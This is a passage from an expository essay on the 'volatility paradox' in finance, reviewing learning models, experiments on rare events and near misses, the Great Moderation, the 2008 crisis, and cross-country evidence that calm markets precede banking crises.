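In this model, fear falls quickly after a panic and then levels off, because people who know that the dangerous state can return never become completely confident. The second five years of calm therefore reassure them very little. Borrowing rises as fear falls, so most of the extra risk-taking comes within a few years of the last panic. For fear to fade over decades, as Minsky described, people would have to learn less carefully or be slower to believe that the danger has passed.

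Krishnamurthy and Li compare three versions of the model. In the first, people believe that panics occur at a constant frequency. In the second, they learn rationally, and in the third, they have diagnostic expectations. The credit spread is the extra interest that risky borrowers pay compared with safe ones.

| | Fixed beliefs | Rational learning | Diagnostic expectations | Historical data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
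| Credit spread before a crisis, compared with normal (standard deviations) | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| Effect of high bank credit on the chance of a crisis next year (percentage points) | +0.13 | +4.05 | +3.85 | +2.11 |
| Effect of low credit spreads on the chance of a crisis within three years (percentage points) | −5.94 | +5.67 | +7.40 | +12.90 |
| Fall in output in a crisis | 8.9% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.1% |

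All three versions produce a deep recession, but the version with fixed beliefs gets the period before it wrong. Bankers in that version know that heavy borrowing makes a panic more damaging, so they charge more for risk as a crisis approaches, and credit spreads rise when they should fall. Volatility also drifts up before crises in that version. It drifts down only in the versions where people learn, and this decline is the pattern that gave the volatility paradox its name.

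Learning affects the chance of a crisis in two opposite ways. After a calm spell, panics really are less likely, but banks have borrowed more, so a panic is more likely to become a crisis. With Krishnamurthy and Li's parameter values, the effect of borrowing is larger. When bank credit is in its highest fifth, the chance of a crisis within three years is nearly 20% under rational learning, compared with roughly 12% on average. Bankers knowingly accept this risk because small losses hardly hurt them in such a period, and they gamble on avoiding a large one.

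The comparison is good evidence that something besides the banks' wealth has to change in the years before a crisis, but weaker evidence that beliefs are what changes. Krishnamurthy and Li did not test a version in which beliefs stay fixed and borrowing limits loosen with recent volatility, as in models with value-at-risk rules. They also note that the link between low spreads and later crises depends on how much lenders recover after a default. The comparison with history is also loose, because the model's credit spreads cover the year before a crisis and the historical ones cover the five years before.

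Rational learning and diagnostic expectations fit the data about equally well once Krishnamurthy and Li adjust the other values in each version of their model, so the results can't be used to determine whether investors learn rationally or overreact to recent news. The difference matters more for policy. Camous and Van der Ghote, in *Evaluating the Financial Instability Hypothesis*, find that extrapolating too far from recent events makes booms larger and busts deeper when investors also borrow against collateral. In their model, a regulator with accurate beliefs tightens limits on risk-taking during booms, while one who shares the investors' beliefs tends to do so after the bust.

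### Rare losses in the laboratory

Experiments can directly test how people respond to a danger they have not experienced. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between simple gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The others had to learn the odds by sampling each gamble on a computer as often as they liked before making one real choice.

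In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned from experience. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of gaining 32, only 20% of those who learned from experience gambled, compared with 48% of those who read the odds. In both problems, people who learned from experience chose as if the rare event hardly counted, which a general taste for risk would not explain.

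Small samples explain much of this result. The typical student drew about 15 samples, seven or eight from each gamble. An event with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven draws. Many students ignored the large loss because they did not know it existed.

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They confirmed the gap and found that small samples were its largest cause. Some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as its probability predicted, so people also seem to give rare events too little weight.

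Small samples are a problem in banking. If a country has a 4% chance of a banking crisis each year, someone who works in its banks for twenty years has a 44% chance of never living through one. But bankers can also read about crises, which the students who sampled could not do. These experiments don't show whether bankers behave more like the students who read the odds or the ones who sampled them.

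### Near misses

The experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) comes closer to the bankers' position, because some participants had both the odds and a record of past outcomes. Participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover on through bad weather that might wreck it. Everyone was told the same odds of damage, but some also learned that earlier rovers had come through similar weather unharmed. Those people were more willing to drive on. They did not dispute the stated odds but felt less endangered by them.

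In another study, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of a space mission that had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The manager's decisions were the same in each case. People rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and better than the one whose mission had failed.

In a near miss, something goes wrong but no disaster follows. The episode is evidence of safety if a safeguard worked as designed, but a warning if luck prevented the disaster. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, foam had broken off the fuel tank on many flights without destroying a shuttle, and NASA managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The difference between working safeguards and luck matters for any record of minor failures without a disaster, including the one that AI developers rely on.

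### Booms, busts and perceived variance

Hertwig's students and Dillon and Tinsley's participants had some reason to learn about the risks they were judging. Cohn, Engelmann and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for Countercyclical Risk Aversion*, tested whether a market boom or crash affects risk-taking even when it carries no information about the risk being taken. They showed 162 financial professionals a chart of an imaginary stock market either booming or crashing, and asked how they would invest in it. The professionals then decided how much real money to put into an unrelated gamble. Those who had seen the crash were more fearful and invested less, including when they knew that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. Since they knew the odds, the chart must have changed their willingness to take the risk rather than their estimate of it.

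Later researchers have struggled to reproduce this with other people. Alempaki, Starmer and Tufano (2019), in *On the Priming of Risk Preferences*, found no systematic effect in a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants from a wider population. This far larger sample makes a general effect of this kind doubtful, but the question remains open for professionals, who may respond more strongly to a picture of a crash.

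In *Market Shocks and Professionals' Investment Behavior*, Huber, Huber and Kirchler (2021) ran the same investment experiment with finance professionals in December 2019 and again in March 2020, after the pandemic had caused share prices to fall sharply. Investments were 12% lower in March, although the professionals' price forecasts had not changed. Yet the March group considered the experimental asset less risky than the December group had. Huber and colleagues suggest that it seemed mild compared with the real market the professionals were watching every day.

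Payzan-LeNestour, Balleine and colleagues (2016) had already found this kind of contrast in laboratory work on perception, reported in *Variance After-Effects Distort Risk Perception in Humans*. People watched displays that varied a lot or very little, then judged the variance of a new display. After high variance, the new display seemed steadier than it was, and after low variance it seemed more erratic. The researchers compare this with staring at a waterfall, after which the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards.

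This effect points against the idea that calm makes people underestimate risk. After a quiet spell, an ordinary fluctuation should alarm investors and lead them to borrow less. The two findings may be compatible, however, because they concern different judgements. Hertwig's students judged the likelihood of a loss that many of them had never seen, while the people watching displays judged movements they could see. A banker might therefore ignore the possibility of a crash throughout a long calm and then overreact to the first moderate fall in prices. That would be worse than either bias alone, because the banker would enter the fall with too much debt and then sell too quickly. No experiment described here tested both judgements in the same people.

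### From short sessions to long careers

Experiments have an advantage over financial history because they assign people to groups at random. Cheap credit cannot explain why one group of students gambled more than another, so the difference must come from what the experimenters varied. The experiments by Hertwig and colleagues and by Dillon and Tinsley are therefore direct evidence that a record without disasters can make people take more risk. There is much weaker evidence that a rising market makes people take more risk by changing their mood.

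The size of the effect in a bank is harder to guess. A 10% chance counts as rare in an hour-long experiment, but it is high compared with the chance of a banking crisis. Students who stop after seven draws may be saving effort because only a few points are at stake, and might draw more if they could lose their savings. In that case, the experiments would overstate the effect in banks. But the students also had no rivals earning more, no bonuses tied to this year's profits and no government that might cover their losses. Such conditions could make bankers respond to calm more strongly than students do, even if the bankers judge the danger correctly. One student's choices also had no effect on the odds facing the others, whereas banks that borrow at the same time change the risk for everyone.

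Flood insurance purchases suggest how people judge a serious danger that rarely strikes. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) tracked these purchases in American communities before and after large floods. Purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to their old level, although the chance of another flood had not changed. Gallagher found that the pattern fitted people who learn sensibly from the floods they remember but have forgotten older ones or never heard of them. The comparison with finance is limited, because forgetting a flood does not make the next one larger.

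## The Great Moderation and the crisis of 2008

Between 1984 and late 2007, the United States had only two recessions, both mild. In *The Great Moderation*, Bernanke (2004) counted four in the fifteen years before 1984, two of them deep. The calm ended in the worst banking crisis since the 1930s. People who invoke the volatility paradox usually mean this sequence, although output, share prices and house prices did not all become less volatile at the same time, and bankers had reasons besides the calm to borrow heavily.

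### How much steadier the economy became

Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, measured US output growth over four-quarter periods. Its standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points in 1960–1983 and 1.6 in 1984–2001. If growth averages 3%, a year one standard deviation below average has growth of 0.3% with the earlier figure and 1.4% with the later one. The next table compares the same two periods for other parts of the economy.

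| American series | Standard deviation in 1984–2001 as a share of 1960–1983 |
|---|---|
| Changes in inflation | 48% |
| Investment in housing | 52% |
| Output | 59% |
| Consumption | 62% |
| Employment outside farming | 62% |
| Changes in the three-month Treasury bill rate | 71% |
| Other fixed investment | 87% |
| Changes in the ten-year Treasury bond rate | 113% |

Most rich countries had a similar experience. Blanchard and Simon (2001), in *The Long and Large Decline in U.S. Output Volatility*, measured growth from one quarter to the next, which gives smaller figures. In the 1960s, the standard deviation ranged from a little under 1% in the United States to about 1.5% in Germany. By the late 1990s, it was around 0.5% in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. The decline came earlier in Germany and later in Canada. Japan was the exception among the seven large economies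 they studied. Its output also became steadier until the late 1980s, but its volatility rose above its initial level in the slump of the 1990s.

Economists disagreed about whether the change was sudden. Blanchard and Simon saw a gradual decline that began in the 1950s or earlier, interrupted by the inflation of the 1970s. Stock and Watson thought the evidence better fitted a sharp drop, which they estimated happened around 1984. About 40% of the 168 series they examined had a significant break between 1983 and 1985. A sudden drop is hard to explain by a slow change such as the growth of the service sector.

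Smaller fluctuations also made expansions longer. Blanchard and Simon fitted a simple equation for output growth to 1947–1981 and another to 1982–2000, then used each to simulate a long artificial history. The average expansion lasted 17 quarters with the first equation and 51 with the second. When they put the larger shocks of the earlier period into the later equation, the average dropped to 14 quarters, so the smaller shocks accounted for nearly all of the difference.

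They also checked whether the economy had just experienced fewer large shocks. Even after they allowed for lower growth in recessions, the standard deviation of the shocks fell from about 1.2% a quarter to 0.4%. They found no sign that large shocks had become less likely. Instead, the routine changes in output from one quarter to the next had become smaller.

Statistics of this kind provide very little information about banking crises. Anyone who borrowed more because of the Great Moderation was assuming, like Bookstaber's investors, that large falls had shrunk along with everyday movements. The data could not support that assumption, because they began after the Second World War and contained no banking crisis on the scale of the 1930s.

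### Better policy, a different economy or good luck

Economists offered three explanations for the change: central banks had improved, the structure of the economy had shifted, or the shocks had become smaller by luck.

Stock and Watson tested several structural changes and found that most of them explained little. One of these was the shift from manufacturing to services, which fluctuate less. When they recalculated output with every sector's share fixed at its 1965 level, the standard deviation still fell from 3.1% to 1.8%, because output had become steadier within each sector.

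Better inventory control may have smoothed production from month to month, but it doesn't explain why whole years became steadier. With computers, firms can match production to sales more closely and avoid building up goods that they later have to clear. The quarterly volatility of durable-goods production fell by 53%, while that of sales fell by only 21%. Over four quarters, however, the declines were almost equal, at 38% and 35%.

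Mortgage lending, later central to the crisis of 2008, changed in the 1970s and 1980s. Lenders introduced adjustable-rate mortgages and began to sell bundles of mortgages to investors, and savings and loan associations lost business to other lenders. These changes could have steadied housebuilding if they made mortgages easier to get when credit was tight. The standard deviation of growth in housing investment fell from 14.2 percentage points in 1981 to 6.0 in 1985. Stock and Watson doubted that the changes in lending were the main cause, because lending changed over many years and the drop in volatility was abrupt.

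Bookstaber and Minsky would expect easier credit to produce some calm for a time. The timing is evidence against easier credit as the main cause of the drop in volatility around 1984, but credit may still have helped prolong the calm afterwards.

To test the effect of monetary policy, Stock and Watson built a small model of output, inflation, interest rates and commodity prices. They estimated how the Federal Reserve had responded to the economy in 1960–1978 and in 1984–2001, then combined the policy of one period with the shocks of the other. The table shows the standard deviation of output growth in each combination, with other features of the economy kept as they were in the earlier period.

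| | Policy of 1960–1978 | Policy of 1984–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks of 1960–1978 | 2.54% | 2.41% |
| Shocks of 1984–2001 | 1.59% | 1.50% |

Changing the shocks removes more than a third of the volatility, while changing the policy makes little difference. In this version of the model, better policy accounts for 14% of the fall in the variance of output growth (the square of the standard deviation). The share depends on how strongly interest rates affect spending and how far ahead firms look when they set prices. In a few versions, policy accounts for more than half of the fall, but Stock and Watson considered the largest estimates implausible because they required the Federal Reserve to have reacted extremely strongly to inflation.

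Overall, Stock and Watson estimated that better policy accounted for 10–25% of the fall in volatility and smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices for 20–30%. They attributed the remaining 40–60% to "other, unknown forms of good luck". An earlier version, *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (Stock and Watson, 2002), had put the share for policy at 20–30%.

That last category covers any causes they could not identify that made output easier to forecast. Calling it luck assumes it came from outside the economy. If banks with plenty of equity were absorbing disturbances, as they do in the model of Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, forecasting errors would also have shrunk, and a statistician could have mistaken the banks' effect for good luck. The estimates neither show that this happened nor rule it out.

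### Bernanke's case for monetary policy

Bernanke, then a Federal Reserve governor, accepted in his February 2004 speech that all three explanations probably contained some truth, but he thought economists had given monetary policy too little credit.

He began with the choice central banks face when a jump in oil prices raises inflation and reduces output. Raising interest rates to control inflation makes the fall in output worse, while cutting them to support output adds to inflation. Even a central bank that makes no mistakes can keep inflation or output steadier only by letting the other vary more. The Taylor curve, named after the economist John Taylor, shows the best available combinations of inflation and output variability.

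After 1984, output and inflation both became steadier. The Federal Reserve could not have achieved this just by giving more weight to inflation, because output would then have become less steady. Either its earlier policy had been worse than the trade-off between steady inflation and steady output allowed, or luck or structural change had improved that trade-off.

Bernanke argued that the Federal Reserve performed badly in the late 1960s and 1970s because of two mistaken beliefs. Policymakers thought they could keep unemployment at 4% or lower without raising inflation. They also blamed inflation on unions, powerful companies and commodity prices, which they could not control. They let inflation rise, then periodically tried to stop it, and these reversals destabilised output as well.

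Bernanke also responded to those who attributed the Great Moderation to smaller shocks. By his account, Stock and Watson's second paper, *Has the Business Cycle Changed?* (2003), found that under the old policies, inflation after 1984 would have been clearly worse but output about as volatile. He replied that economists infer shocks from movements that their models fail to explain, and that policy can affect those movements. For example, when people trust the central bank to control inflation, firms pass on less of a rise in oil prices, so the same rise appears in the data as a smaller shock.

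This objection to the method is reasonable, but Bernanke admitted that researchers had hardly tested several of the channels he proposed. He also questioned whether policy had changed abruptly enough to explain a sharp drop in volatility. The 1950s were another difficulty, because output fluctuated a lot even though inflation was stable.

He ended by saying he was optimistic because he was confident policymakers would remember the lessons of the 1970s, which were about inflation. He mentioned deeper and more sophisticated financial markets as a possible source of stability, but did not discuss how much banks had borrowed. He also warned that if the stability was mainly due to luck, volatility might return to the levels of the 1970s.

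Stock and Watson gave a stronger warning. They attributed most of the improvement to luck, so they thought the calm could be "a hiatus before a return to more turbulent economic times". But they too were warning that the shocks might grow again. Neither warning included the volatility paradox, in which calm itself leads people to make the system more fragile, so the crisis did not fully confirm either one.

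### Steady output and volatile markets

Financial markets did not become steadier as output did. The ten-year Treasury bond rate became slightly more volatile after 1984. Stock and Watson also found no significant change in the variance of the Standard & Poor's composite index of American share prices. The period included the crash of October 1987 and the collapse of technology shares after 2000.

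*Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) compares stock-market volatility across five periods in up to 60 countries. It reports that average volatility was highest in 1985–2006, which it calls the Great Moderation. This is surprising because the paper begins by mentioning the low volatility in the United States before 2008.

The choice of years is part of the explanation. Their figure covers 1800–1872, 1873–1913, 1919–1938, 1949–1972 and 1985–2006, so it leaves out both world wars and the turbulent markets of 1973–1984. The maximum is only the highest of these five averages. The averages also combine many countries, including emerging ones, whose share prices are more volatile on average. In the United States alone, volatility was highest during the Great Depression.

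A long average can also hide a short calm. If volatility is 20% for eighteen years and 10% for the next four, the 22-year average is still 18.2%. American share prices were calm for only a few years before the crisis, whereas output had been calm for more than twenty. The VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for American shares over the next month, averaged about 13 in both 2005 and 2006, compared with a long-run average of about 20.

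Steady output and quiet markets could affect borrowing in different ways. Steady output helps borrowers meet their payments, the kind of stability Minsky had in mind. A bank that sets its leverage by value-at-risk responds to market prices, usually over the last few years or less, so the quiet markets of 2004–2006 mattered much more to it than the steady economy since 1984. If value-at-risk was the main link between calm and leverage, the period to study is 2004–2006 rather than the whole Great Moderation.

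### What the investment banks did

Large American investment banks provide some direct evidence of this link. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) found that financial firms had higher leverage when their value-at-risk was lower. It focused particularly on Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley, the five large investment banks that did not belong to commercial banking groups. By the end of 2007, most of the five had leverage of about 30. At that level, a 3.3% fall in the value of a firm's assets wipes out its equity.

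Adrian and Shin explain the pattern with a model in which firms adjust their borrowing to keep their probability of default constant. When large losses become more likely, a firm has to reduce its leverage substantially, as banks do under the value-at-risk rule.

Their findings suggest that large firms behave as described in the volatility-based models. They do not show that the calm caused the borrowing, because borrowing can also steady prices, as Bookstaber argued, and cheap credit could have caused both. The evidence on these five firms also comes mainly from one boom and one crash.

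Their leverage also doesn't explain why they bought so many assets linked to mortgages. A firm with leverage of 30 that held only Treasury bills would have survived the fall in house prices. To buy the mortgage assets, the firms' managers had to believe that mortgages were safe, or not care whether they were.

### What bankers expected of house prices

*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (2008), by Kristopher Gerardi and colleagues, examines what analysts at large banks had written about mortgages before the crash. One of its examples is an August 2005 Lehman Brothers report on subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. The report gave several scenarios for house prices, with the probability of each and the losses that would follow.

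In the worst scenario, which the analysts called a meltdown, house prices fell 5% a year for three years, or about 14% in total, and then began to rise again. The analysts gave this scenario a 5% probability and expected it to cost investors about 17% of the value of the loans. National house prices fell by roughly a quarter between 2006 and 2012.

The analysts understood fairly well that falling house prices would cause heavy losses. Their main mistake was to think a large fall was very unlikely. They gave the meltdown scenario a probability of 5%, so it added less than 1 percentage point to the expected loss. At 50%, it would have added 8.5 points. A better model of how borrowers default would have made little difference unless it also changed that probability.

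American house prices had not fallen steeply across the whole country since the 1930s, so a forecast based on recent decades would naturally give a large national fall a very low probability. The calm record that misled people here was of house prices, and it was calm only in that prices had not crashed. They were rising unusually fast in the years before the peak. Analysts may therefore have been extrapolating from a boom rather than responding to low volatility, and the scenarios don't show which.

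Written forecasts may also differ from what people privately believe, since an analyst whose employer sells mortgage securities has reasons to sound confident. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong avoided this problem by studying what people in the business did with their own money. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) compares the home purchases and sales of 400 managers who worked in securitisation, the business of turning loans into securities for sale, with those of lawyers and of share analysts who did not specialise in property.

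If the managers had expected a crash, many should have sold their homes, moved somewhere cheaper or at least avoided buying second homes. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this. The managers timed the market no better than the comparison groups, and some bought more aggressively during the boom.

This is good evidence against the idea that most people in the business knew a crash was coming and sold mortgages anyway. It is weaker evidence about the people at the top of the banks, because the sample was mainly middle managers. Families also choose homes for schools and jobs, and may stay put even when they expect prices to fall. The managers' optimism could have come from long experience of stable prices, from the boom itself, or from working among people who made their living from mortgages.

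### Other causes of the crisis

Several other explanations of the crisis do not depend on a preceding period of calm. The Federal Reserve kept its main interest rate at 1% from June 2003 to June 2004, which made mortgages cheaper and helped raise house prices. Money from abroad also held down long-term rates. By 2006, the United States was borrowing the equivalent of about 6% of its national income from other countries each year, and foreign central banks were large buyers of its government bonds. Other investors who wanted safe assets bought securities that banks had made from mortgages.

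These causes are partly linked to the Great Moderation. A central bank can keep interest rates low for longer when inflation is low and steady, so if the Federal Reserve kept them too low, stable inflation helped make that possible. But those low rates would have encouraged borrowing even if no one thought the economy had become safer.

Lenders who expected a rescue also had less reason to worry about risk. Investors had long assumed that the government would back Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that bought and guaranteed mortgages, and in September 2008 the government took control of both. The expectation of a rescue explains the behaviour of lenders better than that of shareholders. Shareholders of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, including executives with large holdings, lost nearly all of their investment.

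Weak regulation let firms take these risks. Much of the lending took place outside ordinary commercial banks, in investment banks and in separate companies that banks set up to hold mortgage securities. Lenders that sold their mortgages also had an incentive to overstate the quality of borrowers, as Wray and Tymoigne described. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results. A lender who expects house prices to keep rising can also be careless about borrowers' incomes, since the higher price would cover the loss if a borrower defaulted.

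Calm could have made each of these problems worse. Regulators had less reason to intervene when banks were reporting few losses, and the agencies that rated mortgage securities had few defaults to learn from. Calm probably contributed most to the leverage of financial firms, which Adrian and Shin found was directly linked to measured risk. There is much less evidence that it caused the housing boom. The causes operated together and strengthened one another, so this evidence gives no sound basis for assigning each a percentage.

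### Whether the Great Moderation ended in 2008

One severe recession does not necessarily mean that routine quarter-to-quarter fluctuations have grown again, although many people assumed that the recession of 2007–2009 had ended the Great Moderation. Blanchard and Simon had treated recessions and routine fluctuations separately when they allowed for recessions in their calculations.

*The Two Greatest*, a 2014 paper by María Dolores Gadea, Ana Gómez-Loscos and Gabriel Pérez-Quirós, tested for a new break in output volatility. Pérez-Quirós had been one of the economists who first dated the drop in volatility to 1984. The paper concluded that the recession had not ended the Great Moderation and that output volatility remained low. If so, the worst banking crisis in more than seventy years occurred within a period of low routine volatility.

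The pandemic caused a much larger disturbance. American output fell by about 7.9% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 7.8% in the third. Blanchard and Simon measured volatility as the standard deviation of quarterly growth over the latest twenty quarters. If output had grown by exactly 0.6% in each of the other eighteen, the standard deviation would be 2.6%, well above the roughly 1.5% they found for the early 1950s. Both pandemic quarters dropped out of the calculation in the third quarter of 2025. If growth had stayed at 0.6% until then, the standard deviation would have fallen to zero.

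Whether the economy is still calm therefore depends on how one treats two exceptional quarters. In *How to Estimate a Vector Autoregression after March 2020* (2022), Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri found that statisticians could acceptably leave the pandemic months out of their models when estimating how the economy normally behaves, but that doing so when forecasting greatly understated the uncertainty.

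Inflation is clearer evidence that at least part of the Moderation was interrupted. American consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest increase in about forty years. The kind of instability that Bernanke had discussed in 2004 thus returned more than a decade after the banking crisis, so macroeconomic and financial instability evidently do not have to occur together.

### One crisis as evidence

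The crisis of 2008 alone showed that a country's banks can collapse even after twenty years of steady output and inflation. It also showed that large financial firms may borrow most when their own estimates of risk are low.

The Great Moderation and the crisis that followed it cannot show that calm makes crises more likely. Even if calm had no effect, a country with the historical crisis rate of 4% a year would have a 61% chance of at least one crisis in any 23 years, so a crisis at some point after such a long calm would have been unsurprising.

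Few people would now cite the Great Moderation as evidence on the volatility paradox if it had ended in an ordinary recession. The earlier savings and loan crisis followed turbulence rather than calm. High and volatile interest rates around the start of the 1980s had badly damaged the associations that failed during that decade.

Canada's output also became less volatile, but none of its large banks failed or needed a government takeover in 2008, though the government bought insured mortgages from them to help them raise money. Steady output was therefore not enough to cause a banking collapse. Canada's regulation and mortgage lending differed from those of the United States in many ways, so researchers cannot tell from this comparison which difference protected it. To find out whether calm raises the chance of a crisis, they need data from many more countries, covering both crises and calm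 periods that ended without one.

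## Two centuries of stock-market calm and banking crises

In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer test whether banking crises are more frequent after calm years than after other years. They collected monthly share prices for 60 countries up to 2010. The American and British records begin in 1800, those of France, Germany and Australia later in the nineteenth century, and most of the others in the twentieth. They also used shorter records of credit and bank leverage to examine the claim about behaviour.

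### Measuring calm against a trend

They calculate a country's volatility for each year from twelve monthly returns, adjusted for inflation and ending in June. This leaves at least six months between the last return they use and the year a crisis begins. Chronologies often date a crisis from a bank run or a rescue, which may come well after the trouble started. Without the gap, some of the turmoil of the crisis would count as volatility from before it.

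Volatility averages 16% a year in the developed countries and 23% in the emerging ones, and it drifts over decades within each country. In Turkey the average is over 50%, so a year at 30% would be calm there and turbulent in most developed countries. To find out what is normal for each country, they use the Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth trend through the data by making the following total as small as possible:

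sum of (volatility − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The first sum grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend bends, so a larger λ gives a straighter trend. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer set λ at 5,000 and recalculate the trend for each year using only data up to that year, so that later events cannot affect what counts as normal.

A year's shortfall is how far volatility is below the trend, or zero if it is above. The average shortfall covers the previous five years. If a country was four points below its trend in two of those years and above it in the other three, its average shortfall is 8/5, or 1.6 points. The average for volatility above the trend is calculated the same way. A logistic regression uses both averages to estimate the chance that a crisis begins in a given year. It also includes income per head, inflation, the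 change in public debt, a score for political competition and any crisis in the previous five years, and it adjusts for region and decade.

The crisis dates come from the chronology of Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. The paper counts 259 crises, and its sample contains 3,700 country-years. The average crisis rate in its tables is 2.9% a year, lower than the 7% obtained by dividing those two totals. The 259 crises probably include many from years without usable share prices, because the list of crises with known earlier volatility has only about 110 entries.

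### Calm years and the chance of a crisis

High volatility tends to precede crises when considered alone, but the relation disappears once the regression includes the other variables, especially inflation and public debt. Unusually low volatility still predicts crises with those variables included.

Danielsson and colleagues estimate how much a "1% decrease" in volatility below its trend raises the chance of a crisis. Both changes are in percentage points, so volatility of 15% when the trend is 16% counts as a 1% decrease. The table gives their estimates for shortfalls averaged over different periods.

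| Years over which the shortfall averages one point | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the yearly chance of a crisis (percentage points) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 1.01 | 0.84 |

An extra 1.01 percentage points raises the average risk of 2.9% by about a third. Larger shortfalls in volatility raise the risk more. If a country would otherwise have a 3% chance of a crisis, the regression's formula gives it a 7.3% chance after five years with volatility three points below the trend.

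Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer suggest that calm has to last a few years to change people's expectations, and that after a decade people are used to low volatility and it no longer encourages them to take extra risk. Their figures only weakly support this. A one-point shortfall over five years involves five times as much calm as one over a single year, so a somewhat larger effect is unsurprising. The estimates are also imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the five-year effect, roughly 0.3 to 1.7 points, covers all four figures in the table. Since the regression uses an average, one year at five points below the trend counts the same as five years at one point below.

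Each point of volatility above the trend adds an estimated 0.66 points to the chance of a crisis. This estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero or from the estimated effect of low volatility. In a 2016 version of the paper, Danielsson and colleagues reported that unusually high and unusually low volatility both predicted crises. The evidence that low volatility predicts crises is firmer, but it does not show that calm is more dangerous than turbulence.

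In the regression, one crisis in the previous five years cuts the odds of a new one by about four-fifths, which would turn a 3% chance into about 0.6%. Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer suggest that people may become more cautious after a crisis. Part of the effect may also come from how crises are counted, because the chronology records only the first year of each crisis, and a country already in one cannot easily begin another.

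### How often a warning would be right

To judge how well low volatility warns of a crisis, they use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Suppose someone picks at random one country-year in which a crisis began and one in which none did. The AUROC is the chance that the model gave the first a higher probability of crisis. A coin toss would score 50% and a perfect model 100%. A model with low volatility as its only explanatory variable scores 76%.

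*Credit Booms Gone Bust* (Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, 2012) uses the growth of bank lending to predict crises in 14 rich countries since 1870, with a score of 72%. Danielsson and colleagues used the same countries, years and crisis dates and obtained 80% from low volatility alone and 85% from volatility and credit growth together. The two models are not identical, but the higher combined score suggests that calm markets and fast lending carry partly different information.

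It is unclear how much of the 76% comes from volatility. The main regression adjusts for region and decade, and Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer do not say whether they kept these adjustments when they calculated the score. The adjustments could raise it a great deal. Crises were common in the 1930s and very rare in the 1950s, so a model that adjusts for decade can rank many country-years correctly without using share prices, but it relies on information that nobody had in 1930. The full regression's pseudo-R², a measure of fit, is 0.106 with the adjustments and 0.029 without them, although the second figure covers more country-years.

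They also ran a stricter test, forecasting crises for each year from 1981 to 2010 using only earlier data. Low volatility improved the forecasts. This is the better evidence that the signal could have been useful at the time, though the test period ends with an unusually large wave of crises.

Even a signal with a good score gives mostly false alarms when crises are rare. An AUROC near 76% is compatible with a rule that catches 70% of crises and gives a warning in 30% of years without one. The table applies that rule to 1,000 country-years with a crisis rate of 3%.

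| | Crisis begins | No crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 21 | 291 | 312 |
| No warning | 9 | 679 | 688 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 21 of the 312 warnings are right, or about one in fifteen. The chance of a crisis is 6.7% after a warning and 1.3% without one, compared with 3% overall. A stricter rule's warnings would be right more often, but it would miss more crises. If it caught only 30% of crises and gave false alarms in 6% of other years, 9 of its 67 warnings would be right.

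A weak signal can still justify a cheap precaution. Suppose a crisis costs 9% of a year's output, and higher capital requirements would prevent half of the crises that follow a warning. The expected benefit of acting on each warning is then 6.7% × 50% × 9%, or about 0.3% of output. A small increase in capital requirements might cost less than that, but a sharp cut in lending would almost certainly cost more.

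### Which countries and years the result depends on

The next table shows how the five-year effect differs between parts of the sample. A negative figure means that calm preceded fewer crises.

| Sample | Country-years | Effect of a one-point shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main regression | 2,134 | 1.01 |
| 1800–1913 | 239 | −3.52 (not significant) |
| 1946–2010 | 1,595 | 0.88 |
| 1985–2006 | 819 | 0.66 |
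| Developed countries | 1,459 | 1.40 |
| Emerging countries | 644 | 0.60 |
| Without the largest crisis waves and the world wars | 946 | 0.81 |

Although the data go back two centuries, three-quarters of the observations in the main regression come from after World War II. Before 1914, low volatility did not predict crises. Danielsson and colleagues point out that few people owned shares then, most banks were partnerships and many crises began with commodity prices. These are plausible reasons for share prices to have mattered less. But with so few observations, the nineteenth-century data are weak evidence for or against the volatility paradox.

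The last row matters more for recent history. Low volatility still predicted the remaining crises after Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer removed the years 2007–2009, the Great Depression, both world wars and the main waves of crises in Latin America, Asia and the early 1990s. The result therefore does not come only from the crises of 2007–2009, which followed a few quiet years in many countries at once.

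They found no significant relation when they used Christina and David Romer's crisis chronology, which covers 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2006. The reason may be the sample rather than how the Romers dated crises, since the Reinhart–Rogoff chronology also showed no relation for those countries and years, but did show one for the same countries over the full period. Forty years of data from rich countries, ending just before the crisis of 2008, were not enough to detect the effect.

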